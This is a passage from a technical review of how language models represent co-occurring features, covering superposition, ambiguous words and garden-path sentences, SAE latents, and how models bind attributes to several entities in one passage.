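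These artificial months may also be a better test of Huang and Hahn's claim than their own network. Under the default settings that Prieto and colleagues list for these datasets, about four of the 12 months are active on a typical input, so the features are not sparse. Months half a year apart are both active on only about 0.5% of inputs, whereas independent features this common would both be active on nearly 13%. Frequent features can therefore form antipodal pairs if the two features in each pair almost never co-occur, even if they are not perfectly exclusive.

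Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours solutions that use correlations between features. To filter out interference, each feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. In a solution like PCA, they add up only to the number of dimensions, which is a tenth as much with 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions. In the networks trained on Wikipedia, words clustered by meaning at 200 dimensions and less clearly at 800, but the clusters returned when the researchers added weight decay. As the number of dimensions grew, different groups changed at different points, with the months becoming nearly orthogonal while the Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern.

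The months become orthogonal when there is enough room and overlap when there is not, which is the same pattern Elhage and colleagues found for correlated features. The main difference is how much error the overlap causes. Prieto and colleagues note that PCA makes correlated pairs indistinguishable in the earlier artificial data, because too much of the variation lies outside the directions it keeps. Real text has patterns shared by many words, so a network can often combine several partial overlaps to recover each word.

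Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add integers modulo 113, with each pair of numbers appearing only once. Its representations formed circles even though the inputs were uncorrelated. The network needed sines and cosines for the calculation, and these trace out a circle when plotted. So a circle of months in a language model would not by itself show that co-occurrence produced it.

The unit of text matters at least as much. The months are correlated here only because each vector describes 20 records rather than a single token. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles in a small transformer, but they trained it to list every word that had appeared so far. An ordinary language model has to predict the next token and can discard much of the earlier text. The experiment is therefore most relevant to positions where a model gathers information from a whole passage.

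### Holding several words at once

Christoph von der Malsburg described the superposition catastrophe, the ambiguity of summed patterns, in 1986. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues at the University of Bristol later trained networks to study how this problem affects them. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), they reported that a network trained to hold several words at once developed units that each responded to a single letter or word, and that it developed more of these units when it had to hold more words. When the network had to store only one word at a time, each unit responded to many words, according to the University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014).

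A follow-up experiment by Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, comes close to breaking exclusivity on purpose. They built artificial words from one of ten initial consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten final consonants. Each word has only one initial consonant, but a list of words usually contains several. They trained a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, either on single words or on lists of up to nine. The vocabulary was either 30 or 300 of the 1,000 possible words.

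Only one of the four combinations, lists drawn from 300 words, produced selective units. Across five repetitions, an average of about 12 of the 200 hidden units were strongly selective for one letter. Removing a selective unit often affected the words containing its letter. In the network examined most closely, recall then failed on about a quarter of those words and on almost none of the others.

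Lists drawn from 30 words also required the network to hold several initial consonants at once, yet no selective units appeared. Bowers and colleagues think that this network resolved ambiguous mixtures by guessing the most likely familiar words. In support of this, it recalled almost no unfamiliar words in lists, whereas a network trained on the same 30 words one at a time recalled 81% of unfamiliar words presented singly. Guessing is also much easier with a small vocabulary. Ignoring order, there are about 590,000 possible lists of six different words from a vocabulary of 30, and about 960 billion from one of 300.

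So the networks did not have to change their layout when features co-occurred, as long as there were few enough combinations to learn. If two senses of a word are active together only in a few familiar kinds of sentence, a language model might also learn what those mixtures mean without separating the senses' directions. It would then be more likely to fail on unfamiliar mixtures.

These results may not be robust, since Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, varied the pressure to avoid the superposition catastrophe and found that more pressure did not produce more highly selective units. The disagreement may matter less for interference than it seems, because selective units are only one way to separate features. Shi and colleagues note that even when features have orthogonal directions, units can respond to several features if those directions do not line up with the units.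 A network could therefore separate its words completely without any selective units. *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands* studies feature directions in recurrent networks that must recall a sequence after a delay.

### The untested middle

The most useful experiment for real text would start with exclusive features and raise their co-occurrence rate in small steps, keeping each feature's overall frequency constant, to find the co-occurrence rate at which the layout changes. No known published experiment does this. Elhage and colleagues used sets of features that always or never co-occur, and Huang and Hahn varied co-occurrence only between groups. Bowers and colleagues increased the number of words held at once, but counted selective units instead of measuring the angles between features.

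Prieto and colleagues' generator of artificial month data has settings that shift the data gradually from almost one month at a time to mixtures of neighbouring months. Their reported comparisons instead vary the number of dimensions and the overall pattern of correlation. The settings could be used to test the effect of co-occurrence, but an experimenter would have to correct for the fact that they also change how often each month is active.

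The formulas give a testable prediction for the network with two sets of two features in two dimensions. If each feature is active on a share p of inputs, siblings are both active on a share q, and features from different sets are independent, then the loss from interference is 2q/3 when siblings are opposite and 2p²/3 when features from different sets are opposite. The second layout should therefore become better when q exceeds p². For features active on 1% of inputs, this happens when a feature's sibling is active on more than 1% of the inputs where the feature itself is. The siblings in the earlier example, which coincided on one in twenty, should no longer share a line.

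The threshold is much higher if the siblings have no other features to share a dimension with. In the previous section's table, with one dimension and only two features, opposite directions are better than a shared direction until one feature accompanies the other on four sevenths of its inputs. A rate of co-occurrence that is too high in one network could therefore be harmless in another, depending on which other features are available.

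Even if the prediction is right, trained networks may not match it closely. In the one-in-twenty example, changing partners would reduce the expected error by only about 2% of the error from storing nothing. Elhage and colleagues found a similar problem when they varied the frequency of one feature among five in a plane. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best layout switched abruptly from a pentagon to two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature left out. Gradient descent often stayed in the worse layout, so they trained each network several times and kept the best result. An experiment on co-occurrence would need similar repetition, preferably starting from both layouts, to distinguish the best layout from the one where training happened to stop.

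## Ambiguous words and sentences inside language models

In the toy networks of the previous section, the experimenter decided which features were active and how strongly. In a language model, an ambiguous word such as "bank", or an unfinished sentence with two possible grammatical structures, may leave two sibling features partly active. This need not be a problem, because the model's next-word predictions should reflect both possibilities. Most studies of ambiguity in language models test whether both possibilities are present, but very few test whether they interfere with each other.

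### Several senses in one vector

Older language-processing systems gave each word a single vector, which stayed the same in every sentence. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what such a vector contains when the word has several senses. "Tie", for example, can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. Suppose that someone labelled every use of a two-sense word in the training text and trained a separate vector for each sense. Under a simple statistical model of how text arises, Arora and colleagues proved that the word's ordinary vector approaches

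v_word ≈ [f₁/(f₁ + f₂)]·v₁ + [f₂/(f₁ + f₂)]·v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the vectors for the two senses, and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times they occur.

One experiment tested predicted vectors for ambiguous words by creating such words artificially. It replaced both words in each randomly chosen pair with one invented word, then trained a vector for that word on the altered text. With ten invented words, the trained vectors had an average cosine of about 0.9 with the predicted ones. The cosine was still above 0.7 when invented words replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

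The formula weights the direction of each sense by the probability of that sense before any context is available. The resulting vector is a sensible summary of a word in isolation, but it can make a rare sense hard to read. If the rare sense accounts for 2% of a word's uses, and the directions of the two senses have length 1 and a cosine of 0.1, projecting the vector onto the rare sense's direction gives 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.118, of which 0.098 is interference from the common sense.

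Arora and colleagues found a related limit when they used sparse coding, a forerunner of the SAE, to recover word senses. They expressed each word's vector as a weighted sum of at most five directions, chosen from about 2,000. For "tie", they found directions for clothing, sports results and cables, but also one for opera singers. Allowing more directions per word did not help, because the extra ones had weights too small to distinguish from noise.

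These vectors describe a word in general, so they cannot show what is active at a particular token. Their closest counterpart in a transformer is the vector that enters the first layer, which is the same for every "bank". Later layers can adjust it to the context.

BERT, an early transformer that reads the words on both sides of each position, usually adjusts an ambiguous word's vector to match the correct sense. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when the context contains both senses. They took 25,096 pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "went" in "went to London" and in "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". They counted an occurrence of the word as misclassified if its vector was closer to the average vector for the other sense than to the average for its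 own.

Joining sentences raised the misclassification rate in BERT's final layer from 2.43% to 8.23%. Adding a random sentence instead did not affect the vectors in this way, so the greater length was not the cause.

This measurement shows that putting two senses in one context does harm, but the harm may not come from interference. Coenen and colleagues suggest that tokens absorb meaning indiscriminately from their neighbours. If attention copies too much of one sense into the vector for the other "went", that vector will end up closer to the average for the wrong sense, even when the two senses have orthogonal directions. Both features could then be read exactly, and the mistake would be in which features the model activated. BERT also lets each occurrence draw on the other, whereas in a left-to-right model only the second could draw on the first.

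### Keeping two possibilities open

The fragment "After the politician signed the bill" has two possible structures. The bill may be what the politician signed, in which case a comma could follow. It may also be the subject of a new clause, as in "After the politician signed, the bill was popular", if the writer leaves out the comma. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, point out that the most accurate prediction is a weighted average over all such readings:

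P(next word) = Σ P(next word | reading) × P(reading).

Suppose that the object reading has a probability of 80% and gives "was" a 0.1% chance, while the subject reading gives it a 20% chance. The weighted average is about 4.1%. If "was" appeared, a model that used only the object reading would have a loss more than five bits higher than a model that used this average. If the object reading is right, including the subject reading adds at most about a third of a bit of loss, so representing both is usually worthwhile.

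How well a network can do this depends on the directions of the two features. Let their strengths be the probabilities p and 1 − p. If the directions are orthogonal, the network can read both strengths exactly. If the features are an antipodal pair, the vector is 2p − 1 along their shared line. The earlier formula then gives a squared error of 0.5 when p = 0.5 and 0.02 when p = 0.9, compared with 2 when both features are active at full strength. Uncertainty should therefore cause less interference than a text in which both features fully apply.

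The network might also avoid the error altogether by representing the single number 2p − 1 along one direction, which determines both probabilities because they add up to 1. However, this number is zero both at even odds and when the ambiguous word is absent. A second direction, active at strength 1 whenever the word is present, would distinguish these cases. Half the sum of the two readings is then p, and half their difference is 1 − p. This method requires the strengths of the two alternatives to have a fixed total, so it fails when a text really contains both, since both strengths can then be 1.

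To show a collision, a study would therefore have to find both that rival features are active together and that one of them distorts the reading of the other or makes the model's output worse, as when an image generator draws both senses of a word.

### Subjects and objects in Pythia-70m

Fragments like the one about the politician come from garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to expect one structure but turn out to have another. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used them to test whether language models represent one structure at a time or several. They mainly studied Pythia-70m, a very small model, and repeated much of the work on Google's larger Gemma-2-2b.

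Hanna and Mueller's main results concern two sets of 24 fragments. One set resembled "After the politician signed the bill" and the other "The guitarist knew the song", where the song may be the object of "knew" or the subject of a clause, as in "knew the song was too long". Pythia-70m tended to treat the bill as an object and the song as a subject, judging by the probabilities it gave to punctuation and to "was". They dropped a third set because neither test continuation was likely enough to be informative.

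To find the SAE latents behind these preferences, they then estimated how much switching off each latent would change the gap in probability between the two continuations. They kept the 65 latents with the largest effects for the politician fragments and 155 for the guitarist ones, and labelled them all by hand. Most latents in the early layers detected single words. One responded only to "the" and influenced the preference even though "the" fits both structures equally well. In the later layers, many latents responded to subjects, objects or the ends of clauses.

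In both sets, more than half of the latents for each reading were active on the ambiguous fragments, and the average activation was between 0.27 and 0.41 for each reading. Hanna and Mueller conclude that the model represents both structures.

At least some fragments must activate both the object latents and the subject latents, because the two average percentages add up to more than 100%, which would be impossible if each fragment activated at most one group. These averages over fragments do not show how many fragments activate both, or whether both groups fire at the same token. Measuring the co-occurrence rate requires counting latents that fire together on ambiguous text, as researchers have done in other work covered later.

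To check that the latents matter, Hanna and Mueller changed their activations. For the politician fragments, they set the subject latents to 2.0 and the object latents to zero at the final noun, and made the latents for clause endings fire at the verb instead of the noun. The model then preferred "was". A similar change in the opposite direction made it treat the song as an object. Changing the same number of random latents had no effect. The results held on almost 16,000 further sentences.

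In Gemma-2-2b, the intervention also reversed the preference in the politician fragments. In the guitarist fragments, it reduced the probability of "was" to almost zero but raised that of the full stop to only 0.4%, so other words probably became more likely.

These interventions show that the latents affect the output, but not what happens when rival latents are active together. They turn one reading off and raise the other to about five to seven times its average activation, which leaves little ambiguity. A test for interference might switch off only the latents for the less likely reading, then check whether the remaining latents became easier to read correctly. Hanna and Mueller did not run such a test.

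A second test for both structures used small networks called parse probes, which take the model's vectors for two words and estimate the grammatical relation between them. The probes mostly favoured the same readings as the model's predictions, but they gave moderate probability to both readings in every layer except the last, where they worked poorly.

The probes are weaker evidence than the latents because they also gave some probability to both readings in most of the unambiguous control sentences. In one control, "rejected" replaced "signed", so the bill had to be the verb's object. Some of the apparent uncertainty may therefore come from the probes themselves.

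The selected latents also explain the model's preferences poorly. Hanna and Mueller measured this with a faithfulness score, which compares the preference that remains after removing the other latents with the full model's preference, and a perfect score is 1. Pythia-70m scored 0.20 on the guitarist fragments and 3.48 on the politician ones, and Gemma-2-2b scored 0.07 and 0.23. The 3.48 means the selected latents produced a preference more than three times as large as the full model's, probably because the selection missed many latents that favour the object reading. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of latents for Pythia-70m and more than a thousand for Gemma-2-2b.

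This does not undermine the claim that both readings are present, which requires only some genuine latents for each. But with so many of the relevant latents missing, it is hard to tell how strongly the model represents each reading. The study therefore supports the view that models represent alternative readings at once, but does not show that the activations match the readings' probabilities.

The rejected reading also shows little sign of causing errors later. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", people often wrongly say that the boy fed the chicken. Gemma-2-2b answered such comprehension questions correctly 83% of the time for guitarist-type sentences and 71% for politician-type ones, where chance is 50%. The latents behind its answers barely overlapped with those that influenced its choice of structure, and changing the earlier latents made little difference to the answers.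 Its wrong answers therefore probably had another cause.

### Later work on garden paths

Controlling how many readings a transformer tracks is difficult, so Timkey and colleagues used recurrent neural network grammars. These models keep an explicit list of possible parses, predict the next word separately for each parse, and average the predictions. The list could hold from one to 1,000 parses.

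When the model kept a list of about two to ten parses, the word that revealed the true structure of a garden-path sentence was more surprising to it than when the list was longer. The correct parse had more often dropped off the shorter list by then. The effect was smallest with a single parse, but only because the model then parsed even unambiguous sentences badly. On ordinary sentences, longer lists gave predictions that better matched people's reading time for each word, with little improvement beyond about 25 parses.

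The parses in these models are separate items, each with its own prediction, so they cannot interfere with each other the way overlapping features can. The experiment therefore measures the harm from discarding alternative parses, not the harm from keeping them. Discarding alternatives presumably harms transformers too, so they would benefit from keeping rival features active until the text resolves the ambiguity.

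People may handle ambiguity differently from language models. Even when Timkey and colleagues removed every correct parse from the list, the models predicted a far smaller slowdown than people show at the word that reveals the correct structure. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) matched human reading times more closely in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* by measuring how much a purpose-built parser changed its probabilities for different sentence structures. This measure also tracks the weights on the alternatives and doesn't show whether their representations overlap.

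*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) raises a more direct problem for work with SAEs. It describes a tool trained to split each Gemma-2-2B vector into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a remainder. On sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, ordinary SAE latents grouped the words according to the misleading structure, while the predictable part grouped them according to the correct one. Only the predictable part gave similar results for these sentences and unambiguous controls such as "The sailors man the boat".

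If this is right, SAE latents may not capture every reading a model represents, so counts of active latents could miss one. Because the model computes its vectors for "The old man" before it reaches "the boat", any trace of the correct structure in those vectors must reflect a possible reading rather than a later correction. However, Lubana and colleagues compared the vectors of different phrases, which is only indirect evidence of what is active at one token.

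### Two senses or one word

A unit that responds to "bank" in both senses may simply represent the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that researchers often mistake such units for evidence of superposition. To separate the effects of word and meaning, they compared four kinds of sentence pairs.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "Bank" as a lender in both | "Bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
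| Different words | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

The study covered 407 nouns and verbs and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, MLP neurons responded more similarly to one word used in two senses than to two words with the same meaning.

Ait Hou and Hwa summarise this by dividing the difference between those two similarities by the gap between the most similar pairs (same word and meaning) and the least similar (different word and meaning). In GPT-2, the result falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. If a shared word adds W to the similarity, a shared meaning adds M, and the two effects add up, the measure equals (W − M)/(W + M), which is zero when word and meaning matter equally. On that assumption, GPT-2's values imply that the word contributes about 87% of the combined effect in the first layer and 65% in the last.

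A high value in the first layer is expected because every occurrence of a token starts from the same vector. For GPT-2, the measure is already 0.71 on those starting vectors. The fall in later layers suggests that context gradually separates the senses, but the extent varies between models. In ELECTRA, a small model that uses context on both sides of a token, the measure drops to 0.25 halfway through the layers and then rises to 0.54.

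SAEs do not remove the overlap. Depending on the model and layer, 18% to 36% of the latents active on an ambiguous word responded about equally to both senses. A GPT-2 SAE with four times as many latents gave similar results, so a larger dictionary does not seem to solve the problem.

It is less clear that all these latents represent words. The study's main example responds equally to both senses of 232 different words and fires on 47.5% of all inputs, so it probably does not detect any one word. A latent for nouns, or for some other property shared by the sentences, would also count as failing to separate the senses. The percentages measure the share of active latents that fail to separate the senses, so they do not show what those latents represent.

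Ait Hou and Hwa also tested whether neurons that separate a word's senses affect GPT-2's predictions. For 53 words, they replaced the activations of 142 neurons at a time with their average values and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse.

| Neurons replaced | Change on sentences with sense A | Change on sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
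| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Blind to sense | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing the neurons for one sense mainly harmed predictions for that sense. But replacing random neurons changed the results for sense A more than replacing the neurons for sense A did, so only the effect of 2.62 is clear.

Neurons for sense A are presumably inactive when the text uses sense B, so setting them to their average activation would make them slightly active alongside the neurons for B. This barely changed the predictions for sense B, which is weak evidence that mild co-activation of rival senses does little harm, although Ait Hou and Hwa did not design the experiment to test it.

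Neurons that respond to a word regardless of its sense may still be useful, since a model has to recognise "bank" before it can work out which kind of bank the text means. Ait Hou and Hwa accept that these neurons probably represent the word at this earlier stage, but argue that they are not evidence of superposition because they encode one word form rather than two compressed concepts. They support this with a probe that could identify the word from these neurons about 85% of the time but the sense only 42% of the time, which is near chance.

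This reply seems right, and it also affects what we should expect at "We met outside the bank". The model may activate a feature for the word "bank", and activate a feature for either sense only after more context. In that case, the features for the two senses are not active together, so they can't interfere with each other.

A word feature could also serve as the second direction described earlier, which indicates that an ambiguous word is present while a shared line records the evidence for each sense. Many words could then use the same few lines, because only one word occupies each token. This fits a result from Coenen and colleagues, who identified senses as accurately from 128 dimensions chosen to separate them as from all 768 dimensions of BERT's vectors. But 128 random dimensions did nearly as well, so the result is not strong evidence for any particular arrangement.

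The word-form objection applies much less to Hanna and Mueller's results. Their subject and object latents respond to many different nouns, so a shared word cannot explain why latents for both structures were active.

### Uncertainty about facts

A model may also be uncertain when the text is clear, for example because it has not learned the answer to a question. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) compared 200 factual questions to which Gemma-2-2B gave varied answers with 200 to which it gave more consistent answers. In two of the 13 layers tested, pairs of SAE latents had stronger negative correlations on the questions with varied answers.

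Harshavardhan interprets the negative correlation between latents across questions as competition between latents that are active at the same time. But the correlation means only that one latent tends to be weaker on questions where the other is stronger, and mutually exclusive latents would show the same pattern without ever being active together. The result is therefore weak support for the idea that uncertainty causes co-activation.

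Another measurement in the same study is more relevant because it uses latents that are active together. For each question, Harshavardhan took up to 50 of the most active latents at the last token and calculated how far their directions opposed one another. Answers were more often correct when the strongest opposition between directions was weaker. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, a score based on this opposition would rank the correct one higher about 69% of the time, compared with 81% for the model's confidence in its next token.

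This links overlap between active latents to errors, as expected if interference causes some of them. But a model that never learned a fact will usually get the answer wrong however it stores its features, and unfamiliar questions may activate a different mixture of latents. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to change the overlap while keeping the question and the model's knowledge the same.

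## Several entities, languages or categories in one passage

The sentence "Alice is French and Bob is Thai" contains two values of one attribute, even though no word is ambiguous and neither person has two nationalities. If a model added the features for everything it had read into one vector, the features for "French" and "Thai" could interfere with each other, since sibling features are likely to share directions. Even if every feature had its own orthogonal direction, the sum would be the same for "Alice is Thai and Bob is French", as in the earlier example of apples and pears. Researchers call keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity the binding problem.

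A transformer can avoid both difficulties by never forming that sum. Each token has its own vector, so the model can store "French" on the tokens about Alice and "Thai" on the tokens about Bob, then use attention to retrieve the one relevant to a later question. Both features are then active in the same passage but not at the same token, so they remain mutually exclusive within each vector, where interference happens.

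### Separate positions and binding identifiers

There is good evidence that models keep entities separate in short texts. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used texts stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked about one of them. They replaced the vectors at one country's token with vectors from a text about a different country, and held the rest of the context fixed. Only the answer about the matching person changed, so the model seems to take each country from its own token.

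The model also has to record which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt found that it adds an identifier to the vectors of each pair. The vector at a country's token is approximately

f(country) + b(k),

where f(country) represents the country and b(k) marks it as part of pair k. The person's token carries a matching identifier, which lets the model find the right country later.

Exchanging the identifiers of the two countries in LLaMA-30B reduced accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now gave each person the other's country. Exchanging the people's identifiers as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

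A model that adds identifiers to countries needs only 210 directions for 200 countries and ten identifiers, instead of one for each of the 2,000 possible pairings. But this works only while the countries are at separate tokens. In a single vector, the sum f(France) + b(1) + f(Thailand) + b(2) is the same whichever country belongs to pair 1, so you could no longer tell from the identifiers who lives where.

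Models can also confuse similar identifiers. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs very similar identifiers, LLaMA-13B's accuracy dropped to about 50%, which is chance. This is closer to alternating interference, in which an identifier absent from a token appears to be present because a similar one is there. It was not simultaneous interference, because each country's token still carried only one identifier.

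The same identifiers seem to work across topics. In texts about three people and their countries, identifiers taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy. Identifiers from the countries task itself gave 88%, and random identifiers or none gave about 30%.

Later studies describe similar arrangements. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) read attributes from separate tokens and combined them into statements such as "Greg is a nurse" and "Laura is a physicist". Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found a low-dimensional subspace with a "cell" for each combination of entity and relation, from which the model retrieves the attribute.

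### Fetching facts from longer texts

Retrieval looks simpler than it is when a passage contains only two or three entities. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer.

To separate the three mechanisms, they ran a model on a second list, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They then copied the vector at the last token into a run on the first list. At the layer they chose, this vector specifies where to find the answer but does not yet contain it, so each mechanism leads to a different word.

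| Mechanism | What the copied vector specifies | Answer from the first list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | The group containing "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pie |

The reflexive mechanism matters most for questions like "Who loves pie?" The model processes text from left to right, so the vector at "Ann" cannot contain the later word "pie". Searching for a name marked with "pie" would therefore fail, and the model instead needs a pointer that leads directly to "Ann".

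With 20 groups, position almost entirely determined Gemma-2-2b's answers for the first and last groups, but it accounted for only about 20% of the answers for the middle groups. The other two mechanisms had more influence there, and most of the answers that none of the three predicted came from groups close to the specified position. By combining the three mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues could predict the model's probabilities for the possible answers with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely. The same general pattern appeared in nine models.

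A model can confuse neighbouring positions without two sibling features being active at one token, because each question is about one group. A longer list has more positions that resemble the right one, so adding entities can cause errors even when the model keeps them perfectly separate. Distance makes this worse. With up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise, especially in the first half of the text.

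A model could make fewer searches by keeping a running summary of the whole scene, but this would put many sibling features in one vector. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a summary using texts about seven boxes. Each text listed the boxes' contents, described objects being added, removed or moved, and ended with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the".

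At that final "the", simple probes on CodeLlama-13B predicted whether an object mentioned in the text was in Box 1 with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Probes predicting which of the seven boxes held each object stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. So the model seems to collect the facts about one box when the question specifies the box. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but a summary that later layers could easily read should have given the seven-box probes higher accuracy.

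Other probes could detect which objects had appeared in the text. Features for several objects may therefore be active together at the final token, without being grouped by box.

Incomplete binding also causes errors. Tang and colleagues found that models handle an instruction like "Remove the jar from Box 2" with a tag that makes "jar" a less likely answer whichever box the question is about. This would cause errors in some cases, such as when another box also contains a jar. They predicted several kinds of failure from this mechanism, confirmed them in the models' answers, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag. The tag would cause the same errors even if its direction were orthogonal to every other, so interference between overlapping directions need not be involved.

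### Two entities on one token

Models can leave each entity's attributes on its own tokens, but they also copy some of this information to later tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, showed this with 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters. Four sentences about each character implied one of 15 traits, such as "patient" or "ambitious". They tested whether a probe could identify the traits of every character described so far from the vector at each sentence's full stop, in layer 45 of 64 in Qwen3-32B.

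This probe had several sets of directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call slots, whereas an ordinary linear probe has only one direction for each trait. The probe learned which slot to use for each character at each token. Training did not specify what the slots should represent, but one came to specialise in the character being described and another in the previous character. The table gives the probe's accuracy over all characters and tokens.

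| Slots | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 29.7% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.7% | 54.2% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 50.3% | 56.3% | 51.0% |

These figures look low because most of the predictions concern characters from much earlier in the text. Of the 144 predictions per prompt, 32 are about the current character and 28 are about the preceding one. A probe that was always right about the current character and guessed the other traits at random would score about 27%. If it were also always right about the preceding character, it would score about 46%. The results for one and two slots are close to these scores. The third slot helps mainly with the first character in the list, whose trait stays readable long afterwards.

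The slots for the current and preceding characters use largely orthogonal directions (the correlation between their probe weights is 0.11). The pattern of similarities among the traits also differs between the two slots (a correlation of 0.34), so the second is not just a rotated copy of the first. Probe weights give the directions useful for reading a trait, which may differ somewhat from those the model uses to store it. But the probe could read both characters' traits from one vector, so their representations must be at least partly separate.

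Sibling features can be active together without clashing because the model stores the current character's traits separately from the preceding character's. In these prompts, no character is both patient and ambitious, but the current character can be patient while the preceding one is ambitious.

The arrangement also makes SAE latents harder to interpret. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that researchers usually label a latent from the text immediately around the tokens where it is most active, so they could mislabel a latent that represents the preceding entity. If someone labelled a latent "ambitious" when it meant "the preceding character is ambitious", its co-occurrence with "patient" would look like a failure of exclusivity.

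### What models use the second slot for

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Bogdan and Lindsey changed the activations for the preceding-character slot in four tasks, each with 200 prompts containing a list like "Alice is tall. Bob is cool."

| Task | Effect of changing the preceding-character slot |
|---|---|
| Name the character who came after Alice | Changes the answer |
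| Say whether any neighbouring characters have opposite traits | Changes the answer |
| Say whether anyone in the list is tall | Almost none |
| Name the tall character | None |

In the first task, the model appears to search for the position marked "the preceding character is Alice" and take the name there. In the second, adding a vector for "the preceding character is uncool" at the word "cool" made the model more likely to report a conflict. This worked when the experimenters changed the input to the MLP layers, but not when they changed what attention carries to later tokens, so the MLP layers seem to compare the two slots directly.

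In the last two tasks, the model relied on Alice's own tokens. This does not rule out that it can use the second copy, because the experiment left the first copy in place, and a model may give the first priority when the two disagree.

Another test used sentences in which attention cannot rely on a token that represents only one person, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." At "food", the model has to connect the word to both people at once. In 400 such prompts, Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at choosing between "food" and "drinks", and much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1, regularly made mistakes. A model that connected only one person to each object and guessed the rest would score 75%, so even that score would not show that it had connected both people.

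Most models were almost always correct when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store each fact on a different person's name. So the difficulty seems to come from binding two people at one token, not from having two people in the text.

Losing track of who does what is a problem that arises when several entities share a context, but it is probably not interference in the sense used here. Features for Alice, Bob, preparing and consuming would not record who does what even if all four were orthogonal.

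Of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly most consistently, so the limitation does not apply to every transformer. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that such models might have a direction for each combination, such as "Alice prepares", or might use slots more fully. They might also put one fact on "food" and the other on the full stop after it, which would again separate the two facts by position.

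### The dimensions that slots use up

Orthogonal slots avoid interference but give up some of the space that exclusivity saves. Traits within a slot can share directions because only one is active at a time, but two slots are active together at nearly every token after the first character's description. This rate of co-occurrence is far above any of the earlier thresholds for sharing, so separate dimensions are the better choice for the slots. Huang and Hahn's toy network arranged its two groups of exclusive features the same way.

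The earlier rule that n dimensions can hold up to 2n exclusive features exactly gives a rough idea of the cost.

| Way to store two characters' traits at one token | Exclusive features | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| One slot shared by both characters | 15 | 8 |
| One orthogonal slot for each character | 15 per slot | 16 |
| One feature for each ordered pair of traits | 225 | 113 |

Sharing one slot uses the fewest dimensions. If the traits formed antipodal pairs and each character's trait were random, two neighbouring characters would have opposite traits only about 6% of the time. But even in the other cases, the shared slot would not show which trait belonged to which character. A separate feature for every combination of the two characters' traits would solve this and restore complete exclusivity, since exactly one combination describes any two neighbours. However, it would take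 seven times as many dimensions as the two slots.

Each further slot requires another eight dimensions in this example, and far more in a model that has to represent thousands of properties. This may be why only the most recent entities, and to some extent the first, are easy to read from a single token, while the model uses attention to retrieve the rest.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applies the same idea to sentences. It describes features as pairings of a grammatical position and a word, such as "the subject is *actor*", and uses these pairings to derive the features that SAEs learn. If every word can fill every position, the number of features is the number of words times the number of positions. Features for different words in the same position exclude each other, but almost every sentence combines features for different positions.

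### Sentences in two languages

Speakers of several languages often switch between them within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. If a model has features for French and Spanish text, a French noun at the end of a Spanish sentence could activate both. Both languages then apply to the same word, French through its spelling and Spanish through its context, whereas the traits of two characters apply to different entities.

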